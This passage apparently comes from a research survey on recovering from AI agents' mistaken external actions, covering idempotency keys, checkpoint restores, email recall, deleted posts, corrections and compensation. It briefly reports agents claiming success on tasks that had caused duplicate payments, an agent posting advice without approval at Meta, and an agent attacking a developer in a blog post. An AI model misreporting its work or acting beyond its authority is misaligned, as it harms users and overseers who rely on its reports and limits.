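When the agents belong to different companies, no single framework records the whole chain of transactions. A caterer's agent might accept the workshop order and buy the food from a supplier within seconds. The organiser's agent can compensate by cancelling the order, but the purchase from the supplier is in the caterer's log. Whether the caterer can return the food, and who pays if it can't, depends on terms that neither agent's framework controls.

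## Lost replies, repeated actions and restarted agents

Sagas, RAC and SagaLLM all use a log of completed steps to decide what to compensate for. The log is reliable only if every step returns a reply. When a reply is lost, the agent has to find out what happened before it can tell whether there is anything to undo.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $200 invoice through a payment provider. It sends the request, waits 30 seconds and gets a timeout. The request may never have arrived. The provider may have made the payment, and only the confirmation went missing. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the payment will go through later. The agent sees the same timeout in each case, but the right response differs:

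| Agent's next action | Request never arrived | Payment made, reply lost | Payment still in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the payment again | Supplier gets $200 | Supplier gets $400 | Supplier gets $400 |
| Compensate with a refund | There is nothing to refund | The $200 comes back | The refund fails, then the supplier gets $200 |
| Do nothing | The bill stays unpaid | Supplier has $200 | Supplier gets $200 later |

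The agent might try to compensate because the firm has since cancelled the order. If the payment never took place, the result depends on how the agent asks for the money back. By default, the payment company Adyen does not allow refunds that total more than the amount it collected, so it would reject the agent's refund request. But if the agent asks the supplier to return $200 by bank transfer, the supplier might send money it never received.

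If an agent does nothing after a request times out, it can't cause a second payment, but it can leave work undone. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) tested models on timed-out requests that had never taken effect. Under the original instructions, the models recovered correctly in 39 of 576 runs. When the instructions defined the intended effect and explained how to recover, the models recovered correctly in all 576.

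### Making a repeat harmless

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries it out only once. If the agent gets no reply, it sends the request again with the same key. If the provider has already paid, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the first request never arrived, the provider pays now. If the first request is still in a queue, the provider acts on whichever copy it reaches first and ignores the other.

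According to *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key, whether it succeeded or failed, and returns that result for every repeat. If the first result was a server error, the agent gets the same error each time. To have the request run again, the agent needs a new key, but it should first make sure that the failed attempt did not charge anyone.

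An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating an action only if the receiver checks the key and still has it on file when the retry arrives. An agent that resumes on Monday may therefore be too late to safely retry a payment it sent on Friday.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how much the receiver's support matters. Li ran agents on simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets, and made requests fail in various ways. At first, only two kinds of request accepted a key. Li then changed the services so that every request that could create a duplicate accepted a key. With this change, agents used keys in 98% of the runs with failures, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. In tests with delayed requests,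 none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

### Keys that change after a restart

A conventional program usually sends the same request after a restart, because it runs the same code on the same data. A language model generates the request again, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a restored agent may write a slightly different one, which the server then treats as new.

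If the model makes up the key, it may make up a different one after a restart. Some software instead computes the key from the contents of the request, but this also fails if the wording changes. If the first payment carries the note "Invoice 1182" and the second "Payment for invoice 1182", the keys differ and the supplier is paid $200 twice. Computed keys can also block a legitimate payment. If the firm owes the supplier two separate payments of $200 and the agent writes identical requests, the provider treats the second as a repeat and doesn't make the payment.

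Li suggests that software outside the model should assign one key to each intended action and attach it to every retry, replacing any key the model supplies. The software still has to recognise that a reworded request refers to the same payment. If it does, and the provider rejects a reused key when the request details have changed, as Stripe does, the worst outcome is an error message.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, found another reason not to leave the choice to the model. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a timed-out request with its valid key and a second key that offered no protection. Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other versions, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time.

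### Asking the receiver what happened

When the receiver doesn't support keys, the agent can look for evidence, for example by listing the provider's recent payments. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is justified when either a valid key protects it or the evidence proves that the first attempt has ended without any effect and can't take effect later. A list with no $200 payment doesn't prove this, because the payment may still be in a queue or the list may be out of date.

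The six leading models in Li's study usually checked before retrying. They caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs when the request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, but in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within ten minutes when its first payment request never arrives. To do so, it must send the request again. Now suppose the first request does arrive but takes an hour to go through. For the first ten minutes, every check gives the same result as if the request had never arrived, so the agent again sends a second one. After an hour, the first payment goes through as well as the second.

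If there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed, the agent can wait until that time has passed and then check. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 minutes.

A check that misses delayed requests can be worse than no check. When agents using the leading models could not look up what had happened, they asked a person in 87% of runs and caused a duplicate in 13%. When they could look it up, they relied on the result and caused duplicates in 28% to 31% of runs. Across the study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a user reading the report would have no reason to ask for a refund.

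A system can prevent a second payment without knowing whether the first went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system that combined keys, a log of intended actions and checks with the receiver. It repeated none of 200 interrupted or replayed actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Xu then turned off the checks and crashed the system just after an action had taken effect. The system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. With the log and related safeguards removed, all 170 actions took effect without the record of completion that a compensation would need. The full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version.

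### UndoBench: the same task with and without a lost reply

An agent that fails after a lost reply might have failed anyway. To isolate the effect of the lost reply, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran every trial twice from the same starting conditions. One run proceeded normally. In the other, an action took effect but the agent got an error instead of a confirmation.

In their main study, Sah and colleagues used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, wiring money abroad and paging an engineer. They ran each workflow with every combination of two small open models from Meta, two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and 20 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 pairs of executions, or 5,760 executions.

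The agents completed 2,406 of the 2,880 normal runs, a competence rate of 83.54%. The conditional recovery rate counts only those pairs and asks how often the agent also succeeded after the lost reply, without a duplicate:

1,124 / 2,406 = 46.72%

So even on tasks the agents could do, they recovered less than half the time. The three methods compare as follows:

| Recovery method | Recovered, out of 802 capable trials | Caused a duplicate, out of 960 trials |
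|---|---|---|
| Resend after any error | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Resend with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local log of actions | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The local log barely helped because it recorded what the agent had sent, not what the receiver had done. The log couldn't show whether an action had taken effect, so the agent usually sent the request again. Zhang's Agent libOS takes a more cautious approach and blocks automatic repeats until there is evidence of whether the action took effect.

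Keys raised the recovery rate by 10.72 percentage points, but with only 12 workflows the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 24 points. Results also differed sharply between workflows. On the three whose receivers honoured keys, agents recovered every time and caused no duplicates. Three others prevented duplicates through their own rules, such as not allowing two release tags with the same name in a project. The remaining six had neither protection, and on five of them, resending with a key caused a duplicate in all 400 trials.

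The gain in recovery came from only three workflows. With keys, 48 more subscription renewals and 28 more wire transfers recovered than with plain resending. The other 10 successes came from a database update, where a rule in the database blocked the duplicate, so the keys may not have caused them.

The problem persisted with more capable models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, two commercial models, completed about 80% of normal runs. With plain resending after a lost reply, they recovered in 21.08% and 21.89% of the trials they could otherwise complete, and caused duplicates in 65.62% and 51.25% of all trials. Keys raised recovery to about 33% for both. When Sah and colleagues then made the receivers in all 12 workflows honour keys, recovery rose to 97.24% (741 of 762 trials), with no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 failures, the model provider returned an error before the agent had called any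 tool.

These duplicate rates reflect the resending policy more than the models' judgement, because the software resent requests automatically after any error. Li similarly found that duplicates rose to 50% of runs when software retried requests without telling the model, even though the leading models almost never repeated a completed action when they decided whether to retry.

Recovery also depends on when the failure occurs. When it came before anything had changed, plain resending let the commercial models recover in 78.44% of trials, since there was nothing to duplicate. When it came partway through a multi-part change, resending never worked on the four workflows tested, even with keys, which can stop a call from running twice but can't finish a partial change. Checking first raised recovery to 25.89%, with all the successes coming from one workflow. On another, a lock file left by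 the interrupted operation stopped the agent from continuing. To recover from a partial change, an agent needs to know accurately what changed and have a permitted way to repair it.

### Deciding from every possibility that remains

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* gives a procedure for making these choices. The software lists every state of the world that fits the replies so far. It can then query the receiver, wait, retry, compensate or hand the task to a person. It rejects any action that could cause new harm in any listed state, however unlikely.

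For the $200 payment, suppose the provider keeps its records up to date and guarantees that every request takes effect within 60 seconds or not at all. The procedure would work like this:

1. After the timeout, three possibilities remain: the request never arrived, the provider has paid, or the payment is in a queue.
2. The software queries the provider, which reports no payment. This rules out a completed payment.
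3. The software rejects a retry, because the first payment could still go through.
4. It waits until the 60 seconds have passed and queries again. If there is still no payment, the request can no longer take effect, and a retry is safe.

Without the 60-second guarantee, step 4 would never rule out a late payment, and the software would have to hand the case to a person.

The reply to a compensating action can also go missing. A refund, for example, is another request to an outside company. If that request times out, the software doesn't know whether the refund went through, and it can't safely send the request again unless the provider can recognise the repeat.

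The researchers tested the procedure in simulation with two models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. In one condition, the models saw the evidence and the list of possible actions. In the other, they also saw a next step recommended by a planning program. The same safety check screened their proposals in both conditions. With the recommendation, the models reached a provably safe completion in 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 of 58 without it (p = 0.0078), and made 272 proposals instead of 399.

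The planning program may be more elaborate than necessary. In a separate test without language models, it completed 28 of 37 cases, and so did three simpler methods. One of them, a set of fixed rules, took 0.14 seconds in total to choose its actions, while the planner took 9.5 seconds. The researchers did not test the models with advice from the simpler methods, so the gain from 9 to 30 is better evidence for the value of good advice than for the value of planning ahead. All the methods also received a complete list of each provider's possible behaviors, which is far more than companies normally publish.

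### Restored agents and work that others have used

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can make it repeat an action. Suppose the agent pays a $200 invoice, receives the confirmation and then crashes. If the last checkpoint came before the payment, the restored agent's context still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. This is harder to catch than a lost reply because there is no timeout to alert the agent that the payment may already have gone through.

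In tests reported in *ACRFence*, all 10 runs that were restored to a checkpoint repeated an external effect, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. To prevent such repeats, a record of external effects has to survive the restore, and the agent has to consult it before acting again.

Even a restore that repeats nothing can leave the agent's work inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a state that software can restore from one that still makes sense after the restore. In its example, an agent reads three people's calendars, lists possible meeting times, picks one and sends the invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can easily return the first subtask to its starting point and run it again, but the new list may not include the time on the invitations. In Korth and colleagues' terms, the invitations depend on the list.

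DART, the system Yang and colleagues built, checks for this before restoring anything. It looks for the failed subtask's latest checkpoint where no completed later subtask has used the results that the restore would discard, and where the restore would not cross an effect the developer has marked as irreversible. If no checkpoint meets both conditions, DART reruns the whole task instead.

Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which later work already depended on earlier steps. Returning the failed subtask to its start never succeeded. DART succeeded in every case and typically repeated only one or two steps, while rerunning the whole task repeated 16 to 29. They also tested LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, whose built-in restore handled the navigation case but failed the scheduling case.

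In a wider audit, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12, and the auditors judged none of the 35 unsafe. Even if those 35 were a random sample, the rate of unsafe restores could be as high as about 8%. DART also depends on people to specify in advance which subtasks use which results and which effects are irreversible. It responds only to failures that the software can detect.

Yang and colleagues describe rerunning the whole task as wasteful but always safe. It is safe only if the task has had no external effects or the receivers recognise repeats. In the calendar example, a rerun would send three people a second invitation, possibly for a different time, and the first would still be in their calendars. To avoid this, the agent would first have to withdraw the original invitations, and by then the recipients might have moved other meetings to make room.

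## Effects that other people have already seen

An agent that has invited three people to a meeting at the wrong time can correct its own calendar, but they have already read the invitation. This is an external inconsistency, meaning that what a system shows after an undo doesn't match what someone outside it has already seen.

Suppose a shop's agent mistakenly lists a $180 coat at $80. A customer sees the price at noon, and the agent corrects it at 1:00. The page is now right, but the customer still remembers $80. An operation on the shop's records can change the page but not what the customer saw, so it could make the two match only by restoring the wrong price.

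Korth and colleagues' test for a perfect compensation doesn't detect the problem because it compares only database states, which don't include what the customer remembers. The customer may be on the way to the shop with $80 even though the price table is exactly as it would have been without the mistake.

### Rewinding an email server

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe an email server built to deal with such mismatches. They wanted to help the people who run servers recover from mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. Restoring a backup would lose all the mail that had arrived since, so their system works in three steps:

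1. **Rewind.** The system returns the whole server, including its operating system, to a copy saved before the problem began.
2. **Repair.** The operator makes whatever changes are needed, such as correcting the filter.
3. **Replay.** The system repeats the users' actions and the mail deliveries since that time, this time on the repaired server.

A program between the users and the mail server records each request before the server handles it, so that the requests can be replayed. It records what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, not how the server changed its files. A repaired server, or even different mail software, can then carry out the same request.

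External inconsistency arises when the repaired server gives a different answer from the original one. Suppose an accountant, Dana, receives a fraudulent email at 9:00 claiming that a supplier has new bank details. Dana reads it and deletes an older message containing the real details. At noon the operator rewinds the server to 8:00, installs a filter that blocks the fraud, and replays the morning. Each type of request comes with three routines for this situation:

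- The **consistency predicate** compares what a request originally showed the user with what it shows during replay. To save space, the system usually keeps only a short fingerprint of the original output. Dana's request to read the fraudulent email now finds no such email, so the check fails.
- The **compensation function** responds to the failed check. For most changes to a mailbox, it inserts a message with an apology, a description of what changed and the reason for it.
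- The **squash function** handles later actions that may have rested on the altered content. It cancels Dana's deletion, so the older message stays in the mailbox, and leaves Dana to decide whether to delete it again.

The software can't determine why Dana deleted anything, so it squashes every later action that does not commute with the altered reading, which here includes other deletions from the same folder. If Dana also deleted a newsletter from that folder that morning, the newsletter comes back. Brown and Patterson expected this routine to change only actions that destroy or overwrite something, so a user may have to tidy up but does not lose a message that might matter.

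Most differences between the original run and the replay need no compensation, because they are the improvements the operator wanted. If the filter removes a fraudulent email that nobody has opened or seen listed, no user can notice the change. The system also ignores changes in the order of messages and the appearance of new ones. It treats a message or folder as inconsistent only if a user saw it originally and it is now missing or different. This rule is a practical choice of Korth and colleagues' relation R, which defines which outcomes are close enough.

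People also react to failures. Suppose a user tries to create a folder with a forbidden name, sees an error, and creates one with another name. If the repaired server accepts the first name, replaying the failed request would create a folder the user no longer wants. The system therefore never replays a request that the user saw fail.

The prototype had about 25,000 lines of code, roughly half of them specific to email. Brown and Patterson tested it with simulated traffic on a server with 10,000 accounts. The delay it added ranged from 62 milliseconds for an empty mail-delivery session to 484 milliseconds for a typical session of reading mail. The log grew by an estimated 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of history for the whole server. Rewinding took almost 10 minutes, and replay processed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived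 at the busiest time. Undoing a busy half-hour would therefore take about 33 minutes, during which users could look at their mail but not change it.

These figures show that the method's overhead was acceptable, but they came from simulated users and so don't measure how confused or annoyed real people would be. Brown and Patterson believed, but did not test, that people would accept changes that came with enough explanation. They pointed to virus filters, which already replaced infected messages with a notice.

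The method also relies on every relevant action passing through one server. If Dana had paid $5,000 into the fraudster's account, the mail server would not have logged the payment, and no replay could have reversed it. Brown and Patterson called unsending email on the internet the most challenging end-user problem and said they did not intend to tackle it.

### What a recalled email leaves behind

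Microsoft offers a way to unsend email, mainly within one organisation. When an Outlook user recalls a message, Microsoft's servers try to delete it from each recipient's mailbox. The average success rate is over 90%, compared with 40% for an older version, according to Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023). The older version required recipients to have Outlook open and could not remove messages they had read. A Microsoft employee, replying to a customer's comment, put the success rate at 98% across millions of recalled messages a day.

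A recall counts as successful when the message disappears from the mailbox. If an agent sends a salary spreadsheet to 500 colleagues and they all read it before the recall, the success rate can still be 100%, because it measures only how well the software changes its own records.

Undoing an action can leave some records of it in place. Recalling an email does not remove copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. The recalled message also still turns up in searches for evidence if the organisation has placed a legal hold on the mailbox.

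At first, recalled messages disappeared without notice, which confused people who had already read them. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) introduced optional notices, which an organisation can send to all recipients or only to those who had read the message. The second setting closely matches Brown and Patterson's rule of explaining a change only to people who could notice it. The notices are off by default, and Microsoft says that senders often prefer a discreet recall.

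An organisation can reduce the problem by persuading others to take part in its undo. By August 18, 2026, Microsoft was rolling out message recall between organisations, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026). For a recall to work, the receiving organisation has to switch the feature on and list the senders it trusts, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) explains. A sender cannot recall a message that has gone to a Gmail or Proton address.

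An AI agent's request to recall a message may therefore work for one client and fail for another, depending on a setting the agent doesn't control. When the recall works, it corrects the client's mailbox, but a client who has already read the message still knows what it said.

### Deleting a post after its audience has gone

A public post has no list of recipients, so the account that deletes it cannot know whom to inform. The deletion may also come too late to protect much of the audience. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied more than two million Facebook posts from US news publishers around the time of the Capitol riot in January 2021. They measured engagement (comments, shares and reactions) and predicted how much each removed post would have received if it had stayed up.

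Ninety percent of engagement came within 30 hours of posting. In the period before the riot, the removed posts stayed up for a median of 21 hours, and removing them prevented only 21% of their predicted engagement. Nearly a week after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, and those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' predicted engagement.

The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had removed a post. Their daily checks could also miss posts that lasted less than a day, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent notices its mistake after five minutes. But an agent that reviews its posts once a day would often be too late to prevent most of the reaction.

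Deleting a post also doesn't delete copies of it. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes people capturing posts because they expect the author to delete them. They can then share the screenshots in private chats where the author will never find them. In one example, the actor Charlie Sheen posted a personal phone number on Twitter and deleted it almost immediately, but other users had already taken screenshots. The paper's examples show that even a quick deletion can come too late, but they don't measure how often this happens.

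Public archives hold copies of some pages whose originals have disappeared. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) found that 12% of the pages people had saved on archive.is were no longer available at their original addresses. Among archived links shared on the social network Gab, the originals were gone for 13% of archive.is links and 52% of Wayback Machine links. These percentages don't measure what share of deleted posts somebody had copied. People may be especially likely to save pages they expect to disappear.

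Public archives often miss even a celebrity's posts. *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram* (2024) reports that they held only 31.67% of the singer Katy Perry's Instagram posts. There may well be no public copy of a small firm's mistaken announcement, but searching the archives can't rule out a screenshot on somebody's phone.

The website itself may keep serving a copy. In an early test by Joseph Bonneau at the University of Cambridge, 7 of 16 websites still had photos up 30 days after users deleted them, according to ITPro's *Websites keep deleted photos, study shows*. Bonneau blamed the networks of servers that store extra copies to make pages load faster. None of these studies followed deleted posts until the last copy was gone, so they don't show how long a copy typically lasts.

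Deleting a post can even attract attention to it. *Forgetting the Forgotten with Letheia, Concealing Content Deletion from Persistent Observers* (2017) describes several web services that collect deleted material from social networks. Someone looking for damaging material can then search only what a user chose to delete, rather than everything the user ever posted.

### Secrets that can be replaced and secrets that cannot

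In March 2026, faulty advice from an AI agent led to a data leak at Meta that deleting the agent's post could not have stopped. An engineer had used the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had asked on an internal forum, and the agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that an engineer who followed the advice made sensitive company and user data visible to employees who should not have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta told The Information that "no user data was mishandled".

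Undoing this takes a separate correction at each stage. Deleting the advice leaves the data exposed. Restoring the access settings closes the leak but does not undo what employees may have read in the meantime. The company could use a log of who opened which files to find out whether anyone read the exposed data and whom to contact. Brown and Patterson's server kept such a record for every message it displayed.

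If somebody did read the data, the next step depends on what they learned. Some secrets, such as passwords, are valuable only because a system accepts them, so the owner can make them useless by having the system reject them. That doesn't work for facts about a person, which remain true no matter what anyone does.

| What leaked | Possible compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | Replace it, so the leaked one stops working | Anything someone did or copied with it beforehand |
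| A personal phone number | Change the number and tell every contact | Unwanted calls before the change, and the trouble of making it |
| Sales figures due for release on Friday | None needed after Friday | Trades that someone made on the figures before Friday |
| A patient's diagnosis | Ask readers to delete and not repeat it | The readers know the diagnosis, and the patient still has it |

Changing an exposed password compensates for the leak without reaching any of the people who saw it. Screenshots can stay online forever because the password they show no longer works. An agent that has posted an access key should therefore replace the key before deleting the post, because anyone who has copied the key can keep using it until it is replaced.

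A replaceable key may protect secrets that can't be replaced, such as medical records. If someone uses a leaked key to copy 50 patients' files before the clinic replaces it, the new key prevents further copying, but those 50 files are still exposed. The owner of a leaked key has to check how it was used before treating the replacement as a full repair.

Reversibility classes also miss this distinction. Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an email to an outsider is irreversible makes sense for a medical record, but it puts an emailed diagnosis in the same class as an emailed password, which the owner can replace in a minute. A more precise label would record what the message disclosed and whether anyone could make that information useless.

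### Belief after a correction

Many mistaken messages are false but disclose no secret, and the sender's main concern is whether readers will stop believing them. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* explains that information can still affect people's memory, reasoning or decisions after an explicit retraction, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect".

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment, which uses a fictional news story, such as a report of a warehouse fire. Some participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire and then read a correction. Others read the claim without a correction, or never read the claim. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. People who read the correction usually rely on the false claim less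 than those who read it uncorrected, but often more than those who never read it.

False information still influences people after it has been corrected, but the effect is small on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The remaining influence amounted to a correlation of −0.05 (p = 0.045). Corrections worked better when they were coherent and fitted the audience's view of the world.

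Researchers disagree more sharply about whether correcting false claims in science works. A meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that corrections were, on average, unsuccessful. The estimated effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute that conclusion, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend it in a reply. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, warns against taking any such average at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. The average is a particularly poor guide to whether an agent can correct a wrong delivery date it has emailed to a client, since the client probably has no prior commitment to either date.

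A false accusation against a person is closer to what an agent might send by mistake. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which a single negative claim strongly damaged participants' impressions of someone. After a retraction, one experiment found a small lasting effect and the other two found none. The three experiments combined gave no conclusive evidence of lasting damage. This is encouraging, but the participants had no dealings with the person and had not acted on the claim.

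A correction may also wear off. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in total, in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but lost most of their effect within two weeks. Reminders about accuracy made the effect last longer. If the same holds for ordinary business messages, an agent that corrects an important error should repeat the correction before anyone makes a decision that depends on it.

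Psychologists also make sure that participants in their experiments receive the correction, but a sender often can't. Suppose 1,000 people read a false announcement and only 400 see the correction. Even if the correction works perfectly on those 400, the other 600 still believe the announcement. For an agent's public posts, missing these readers could easily reduce a correction's effect more than anything the psychologists measured.

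### What a prompt explanation can achieve

A perfect undo is often unnecessary. If, an hour later, the agent tells the three invitees the new meeting time, they may be mildly irritated, but they will probably all turn up at the right time. A false claim that nobody has acted on does little harm once its readers know it is false, and the research on belief suggests that a correction removes most of the claim's effect at first. Correcting a mistake quickly also helps because fewer people will have seen it or relied on it. When the task allows it, holding a message briefly before sending it would help even more.

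There is less evidence that people tolerate changes that are explained to them. Brown and Patterson inferred this from the spread of virus filters. Microsoft added its notices because silent recalls confused people. That supports explaining a deletion, but it doesn't show that recipients were content with the explanation.

Explaining a mistake can also make more people aware of it. On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had attacked a volunteer software developer in a blog post. The site took the article down after 1 hour and 42 minutes, according to its *Retraction* (2026). Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged that the article had attributed quotations invented by an AI tool to a real person. Another news site, 404 Media, then covered the episode in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated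 Article*. People who had never seen the article could now learn about the mistake, but they also learned that the quotations were false, and the person misquoted had a public correction to point to.

Wider attention can help a correction replace a false belief, but it has no such benefit when a diagnosis leaks, because the information is true and a correction can't make people forget it. The clinic should tell the patient and the people known to have received the file, but a public notice that identified the patient would repeat the disclosure.

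An explanation is practically useful, as well as reassuring, when readers may have acted on a mistake. Dana's mail server could not reverse the $5,000 payment or even detect it. If the fraudulent email vanished at noon without explanation, Dana would have no reason to think about the payment again. A message explaining that the operator had removed the email as fraudulent would give Dana a reason to call the bank, perhaps in time to stop the transfer.

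## Refunds, apologies and lost trust

A consulting firm's agent charges a client's card $2,000 twice for the same invoice, notices the mistake and refunds the second payment within a minute. The firm now owes the client nothing, and the client knows what happened. But the client has also learned that the firm lets software charge cards and that the software makes mistakes, so the client may prefer to pay by cheque next time.

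The refund corrects the balance, but the client still has the mistake as evidence about the firm. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) models how a customer judges a company whose trustworthiness they can't directly observe. The customer treats each bad experience as noisy evidence, since a good company can also have bad luck.

Suppose the client starts out 80% sure that the firm is careful. Careful firms double-charge 2% of their clients, and careless firms 20%. After the double charge, the probability that the firm is careful falls to

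(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 29%

If careful and careless firms both refund double charges, perhaps because the card company would force them to, a refund doesn't change the client's estimate of the chance that the firm is careful, which stays at 29%. To raise that estimate, the firm has to do something that careless firms do less often. If 90% of careful firms but only 30% of careless ones would also take $100 off the next invoice, the discount raises the estimate to 55%. If a rollback had finished before the client saw the charge, the estimate would have stayed at 80%.

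### A refund after the wedding

A refund can also fall short because money is the wrong thing to give back. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people new means to the same ends, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg. Ends-displacing compensation, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement, offers different satisfactions that are meant to leave people, in Goodin's phrase, "as well off but differently off".

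Suppose an agent mistakenly cancels a traveller's $400 flight to a friend's wedding, and the airline refunds the full fare. The kind of compensation depends on when the money arrives:

| When the refund arrives | What the traveller can do with it | Kind of compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the wedding, when a seat still costs $400 | Buy another seat and attend | Means-replacing |
| Two days before, when a seat costs $700 | Attend, but only by adding $300 | Means-replacing, but $300 short |
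| The day after | Buy something else | Ends-displacing |

A saga's log would show the same successful compensation in all three cases. Goodin explains that money usually works well as compensation for things people buy and sell, because the owner can buy another one. However, someone who missed the wedding can't buy another chance to attend it.

If the airline added a voucher for a $2,000 holiday, and the traveller enjoyed the holiday more than they would have enjoyed the wedding, then on a standard economic view the debt would be settled. Goodin objects that people have their own plans, and that forcing them to exchange one plan for another violates their autonomy and makes their lives less coherent. He compares this to someone selling your house without permission and pointing out that they got an excellent price, which you might have accepted if they had asked.

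Users of AI agents seem to react similarly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted delegating a task when the agent exceeded its authority, even if they rated the result as successful.

Goodin was writing about governments that impose losses on citizens. A traveller who chose to use an agent has arguably accepted some risk of mistakes. The argument therefore applies less strongly to the traveller than to the couple, who are missing a guest and never accepted that risk.

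Goodin still thinks people should receive ends-displacing compensation when nothing better is possible. He objects to relying on it in advance to justify causing the loss. On this view, it can be right to pay £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but wrong to use that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article about people who lose their homelands, argues that ends-displacing compensation can sometimes even add to the harm. A beach holiday offered to someone who has missed a funeral might do so.

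### Coupons and apologies after late Uber trips

Halperin and colleagues tested their model on 1.5 million Uber riders in 2017. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. They had already estimated that after a very late trip, riders spent 5% to 10% less with Uber than similar riders whose trips had arrived on time.

Riders entered the experiment when a trip took much longer than the app had estimated, usually at least 10 to 15 minutes longer. The researchers divided them into eight groups, one of which received nothing. An hour after the trip, the other groups received an email containing an apology, a $5 coupon or both. There were three apologies: a basic one, one that admitted fault, and one that promised to do better. The researchers tracked each rider's spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupons used.

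| Email | Change in spending after 7 days | Change after 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to do better and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

(Changes are relative to riders who received no email. The standard errors are 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points.)

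The coupon did as well by itself as with an apology. Without a coupon, none of the three apologies had a reliable effect in the first week, and when the researchers pooled the results for all three, the effect had become negative by day 84. Riders opened only about 30% of the emails, so an apology that more people read might have a larger effect, positive or negative. The subject line mentioned the coupon, so riders could learn about the $5 without opening the email.

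The coupon seems to have had more effect than an ordinary discount. In a separate experiment, Uber sent $5 promotions at random times, and Halperin and colleagues estimate that these did 8.3% worse for spending in the following week than coupons sent after a late trip. The comparison is imperfect because the two offers had different terms. However, a study at Via, another ride company, also found that a coupon raised spending after a bad ride but not at a random time. It found that an apology alone had no effect.

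If a late trip costs Uber 5% to 10% of a rider's spending and a coupon wins back 1.5%, then even the best emails recovered only a small part of the loss.

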